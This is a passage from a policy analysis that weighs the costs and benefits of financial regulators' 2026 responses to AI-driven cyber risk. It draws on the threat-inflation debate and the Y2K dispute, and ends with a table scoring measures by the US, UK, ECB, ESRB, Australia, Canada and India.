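Defences also take time to build. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, and a bank is unlikely to replace an old payments system that quickly. If it waits for an attack before starting, it will be unprotected until the work is finished. A reasonable compromise is to do the cheap preparation now, such as designing a defence and identifying which services need it, and decide later whether to pay for building it.

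The value of waiting shouldn't distract officials from estimating ordinary costs and benefits properly. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that those estimates mattered much more than the value of waiting.

#### Harm from the measure itself

A measure can cause some of the disruption it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of a patching backlog, untested patches caused about 132 serious outages a year across the banks that the ECB supervises directly. If each outage cost $1 million, the total would be $132 million a year, more than the $115 million benefit of preventing 10% of the loss when p is 5.8%. A demand for faster patching could then do more harm than good even if administering it cost supervisors and banks almost nothing. A demand for faster testing would be more likely to be proportionate, because it addresses the cause of the outages.

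#### Specialists' time

Supervision takes time from the specialists who fix vulnerabilities. AFME, the European bank lobby, complained to the ECB that some supervisors regularly ask firms to confirm that they know about a particular vulnerability. Answering these requests was a minor task when serious vulnerabilities were rare, but it could become a large one as models find more of them.

If one request took ten weeks of specialist work at each of 110 banks, it would take 1,100 weeks in total, or about 24 years of work for one person. At $200,000 a year, that would cost only about $5 million. But if the banks can't find more specialists to hire, the greater loss is the patches those people would otherwise have tested. The ECB published no estimate of the time its action plans would take.

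#### False alarms

Warnings can frighten customers as well as banks. Before the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail, Australia's Treasury advised that the greatest immediate threat was probably a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times.

If nothing happens after a warning, firms may also take the next one less seriously. Suppose 80% of banks act on one warning, but only 60% act on the next. The second warning then prevents a quarter less harm, assuming the banks are equally important. Nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI, so it is a reason to issue warnings carefully, but not to stop issuing them.

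Officials could protect their credibility by giving a rough probability. If they put the chance of a major event at 10% a year, everyone should expect a quiet year. If they call the risk "severe" without giving a number, as the ESRB did, many people will treat a quiet year as proof that the officials were wrong.

### The charge of threat inflation

Some critics think officials and companies exaggerate cyber threats because they benefit from the fear. Brito and Watkins made this argument about American cyber policy in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), fifteen years before Mythos Preview. They use the term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

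Brito and Watkins mainly compare cyber policy with the period before the Iraq war. Officials in the Bush administration gave the New York Times a story about Iraqi equipment for making nuclear weapons, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper as support for the government's case. They saw something similar when a senator arguing for a security bill relied on press reports that hackers had got into the electricity grid, and those reports relied on anonymous officials.

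Brito and Watkins also objected to impressive numbers that prove little, such as an influential cyber security report's statement that outsiders probed the Pentagon's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They compared a probe, which is not a break-in, to trying a doorknob to see if it is locked.

Critics also complained that officials used evidence of one danger to support claims about another. Spying, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and attacks that destroy infrastructure are separate problems, and proof of spying doesn't show that anyone can shut down a power grid. The growing security industry also had an interest in exaggerating the threat.

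*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, replies that a house whose doorknob is rattled thousands of times a day is probably in a bad neighbourhood. Reliable figures on secret attacks are hard to get, and the post compares waiting for them to demanding an accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. It accepts that contractors chase government money, but says researchers were discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived.

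The reply is right that a profit motive doesn't disprove a threat. Its suggestion to rely on experts to decide what to do is less convincing. An expert in software flaws can say whether a bank is exposed, but that doesn't settle whether a particular fix is worth $20 million or $200 million.

Several parts of the critique apply well to 2026. A count of 10,000 flaws can mislead just as a count of probes can, because many of those flaws would never give an attacker access to a bank. Finding a flaw, exploiting it, taking over a company's network and stopping a country's payments are also different achievements. There is good evidence that models can do the first two and growing evidence that they can do the third. The ESRB's harsher scenarios involve stopping a country's payments, but there is no public example of this.

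However, the public has much better evidence now than in 2011. Anyone can read AISI's results, and software maintainers have fixed hundreds of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The critique applies more to the private American meeting than to the British response, because the British authorities could cite public tests.

The critique also covers only exaggeration, but officials sometimes have reasons to play a danger down, for instance to keep depositors calm. The Reserve Bank of India's claim to be fully prepared and Bessent's reassurance about the November outages had no more public evidence behind them than some of the warnings did.

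Brito and Watkins were open to regulation, but wanted officials to publish evidence, explain why firms wouldn't solve the problem themselves, consider alternatives and compare costs with benefits. They thought companies had good reasons to protect their own secrets, but accepted that firms might neglect harm to others, such as attacks launched from their hijacked computers. Payment and clearing systems have the same problem, because one firm's poor security can stop money reaching many others. The case for official requirements is therefore stronger there than for thefts in which a careless bank loses only its own money.

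### The disputed lesson of the year-2000 bug

Preparation for the year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is the best-known case of an expensive campaign against a computer failure that mostly didn't happen. Older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, according to estimates cited by Slate. On 1 January 2000 there were only minor problems.

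In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke.

Quiggin also argues that officials could have foreseen this. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, even at poorly prepared organisations, and Quiggin says governments should have responded by lowering their estimates and cutting their spending.

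Defenders of the campaign have several answers. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argues that software makers sent their fixes worldwide, so other people's work protected organisations that did nothing. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* disputes the comparison with Italy. Critics said Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million, but Gartner said this covered only the running cost of coordinating the work. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn down.

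The insurance comparison is only a partial answer, because insurance can be too expensive. IDC, another consultancy, estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Computerworld. That is a large sum, but it is between about an eighth and a quarter of the totals in Slate, much less than Quiggin's "most".

Quiggin returned to the subject in *Y2K*, about 25 years after the event, and thought the dispute would never be resolved. In the comments, an engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems said his team had found faults that could have affected tests for millions of patients. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been worthwhile for critical systems that relied on correct dates, but he objected to treating everything as critical, including the microwave ovens at the government organisation where he was a board member.

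Both sides can therefore agree that payment systems deserved more attention than microwaves. The same distinction is useful for frontier AI, because an order to patch every flaw urgently would repeat the mistake of treating all systems as equally important.

The bug is a poor guide to the total risk, though, because everyone knew when it would strike and it wasn't a deliberate attack. An attacker can choose a moment when defenders are busy and use the same flaw against many banks. Waiting for something to break is reasonable when the likely result is a faulty printer, but it is a bad way to deal with an intruder in a clearing house.

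A more practical lesson is to check the results. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the costs and benefits in Australia or the United States, only short official reports that praised the work. Slate likewise notes that a US Senate committee avoided any deep inquiry in its final report into whether the money had been well spent. Supervisors could avoid repeating this by recording now how quickly banks patch and how often they have outages, and comparing banks that moved quickly with those that didn't.

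### Six questions

The formula, its omissions and the two critiques lead to six questions about any official response:

1. Does independent evidence support the concern, and do the sources really differ?
2. Does the measure address a danger that someone has demonstrated?
3. How much will it cost, including outages and specialists' time?
4. Can officials or firms reverse it cheaply if the danger proves smaller?
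5. Have officials said what triggered the measure and what would end it?
6. Will anyone check later whether it worked?

The answers shouldn't be added together, because how much each one matters depends on the measure. A cheap, reversible step can be proportionate even when the evidence is limited. An expensive system that banks can't easily abandon is proportionate only if nearly all six questions have good answers.

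The table applies the questions to the main cases, based on what was public by early December 2026. "Unknown" means the facts needed for a judgement were missing.

| Response | Independent evidence | Fit to the danger | Cost | Reversible | Trigger and exit | Later checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meeting, 7 April | No: Anthropic's account | Unknown: no record of what officials asked for | Low to hold; legal costs unknown | Partly: officials can update a warning, but there is no text to correct | No | Unknown |
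| New York's letters, 21 May | Partly: Google had reported an attack using an AI-developed technique | Yes: basic defences and recovery | Unknown: over 3,000 firms affected | Mostly: guidance can change | Partly: defines a heightened threat but not its end | Partly: examiners can ask about it |
| UK joint statement, 15 May, and later exercises | Yes: AISI's tests, though one claim went further | Yes | Unknown | Yes for guidance; no for any new stand-in facilities | No exit stated | Yes: exercises and a 2027 stress test |
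| ESRB warning, 7 July | Partly: AISI's tests and developers' claims | Partly: strong on patching, weaker on simultaneous attacks | Low in itself | Yes | Partly: reasons given, but no condition for ending it | Partly: quarterly reassessment |
| ECB action plans, due 31 October | Partly: the ESRB's warning and the ECB's own inspections | Yes | Unknown: one questionnaire postponed | Partly: plans can change, but new systems are hard to undo | Partly: a deadline but no exit | Yes, promised: no results public yet |
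| APRA's and ASIC's letters, 30 April and 8 May | Partly: APRA's review of firms, but no tests of the model | Partly: ASIC's is clear; APRA's mixes two subjects | Unknown | Mostly | No exit stated | Partly: further supervision, but no baseline figures |
| Canada's OSFI bulletin, April | Partly: AISI's test | Yes | Probably low: no reply required | Yes | No exit stated | Partly: normal examinations |
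| India's instructions, April | None reported | Partly: sensible aims, but very broad reporting | Unknown | Probably | None reported | None reported |
| US order on Anthropic's models, 12 June | None published | Poor: sorted users by nationality | Unknown, but all customers lost access | Yes: lifted after 18 days, though defenders lost time | No clear standard published | None published |

The American meeting is easier to justify than its row may suggest. If the meeting and its follow-up cost $1 million and would prevent just 1% of a $20 billion loss, they would break even if the chance of that loss were 0.5% a year, so officials didn't need much evidence of danger to justify meeting.

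The case for the June order is the weakest. The order immediately burdened every customer of two models, and the government published no evidence that the danger required this. Even secret evidence about foreign spies wouldn't explain why the order covered every foreigner.

Britain had the best evidence about the models, while Australia learned unusually early about the state of its firms. The British guidance is easy to defend because most of it would also help against other failures. A stand-in facility would be much harder to reverse than guidance, so the Bank of England is right to study the options with banks before it requires one. It would help if the Bank said which findings from the 2027 stress test would persuade it to go ahead.

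Whether the ECB's response is proportionate depends on what the banks do after writing their plans. If each of the 110 banks spent $200,000 on its plan, the total would be $22 million. If that prevented 10% of a $20 billion loss, the break-even chance of such a loss would be 1.1%. But a plan prevents nothing until a bank acts on it. If the actions cost each bank another $2 million a year, the first-year total would rise to $242 million and the break-even chance to about 12%. That chance would be lower if the same work also prevented ordinary outages and attacks. The request for plans was proportionate as a way to find out where banks were weak, but it is not yet known whether the spending that follows will be.

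Hardly any authority has said when it would end its measures. The year-2000 campaign had a natural end date, but models will keep improving, so supervisors have to choose a condition for stopping. New York, for example, could end its period of heightened threat once firms had spent a year fixing critical flaws within an agreed time and the backlog had stopped growing. If supervisors think faster patching should be permanent, they should say so and consult on it as they would on any other rule.

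Costs are the other large gap, and the ECB is well placed to fill it. If the banks used comparable terms to describe the resources in their plans, the ECB could add up the planned spending and specialist time, subtract what the banks would have spent anyway, and publish the total without naming any bank.
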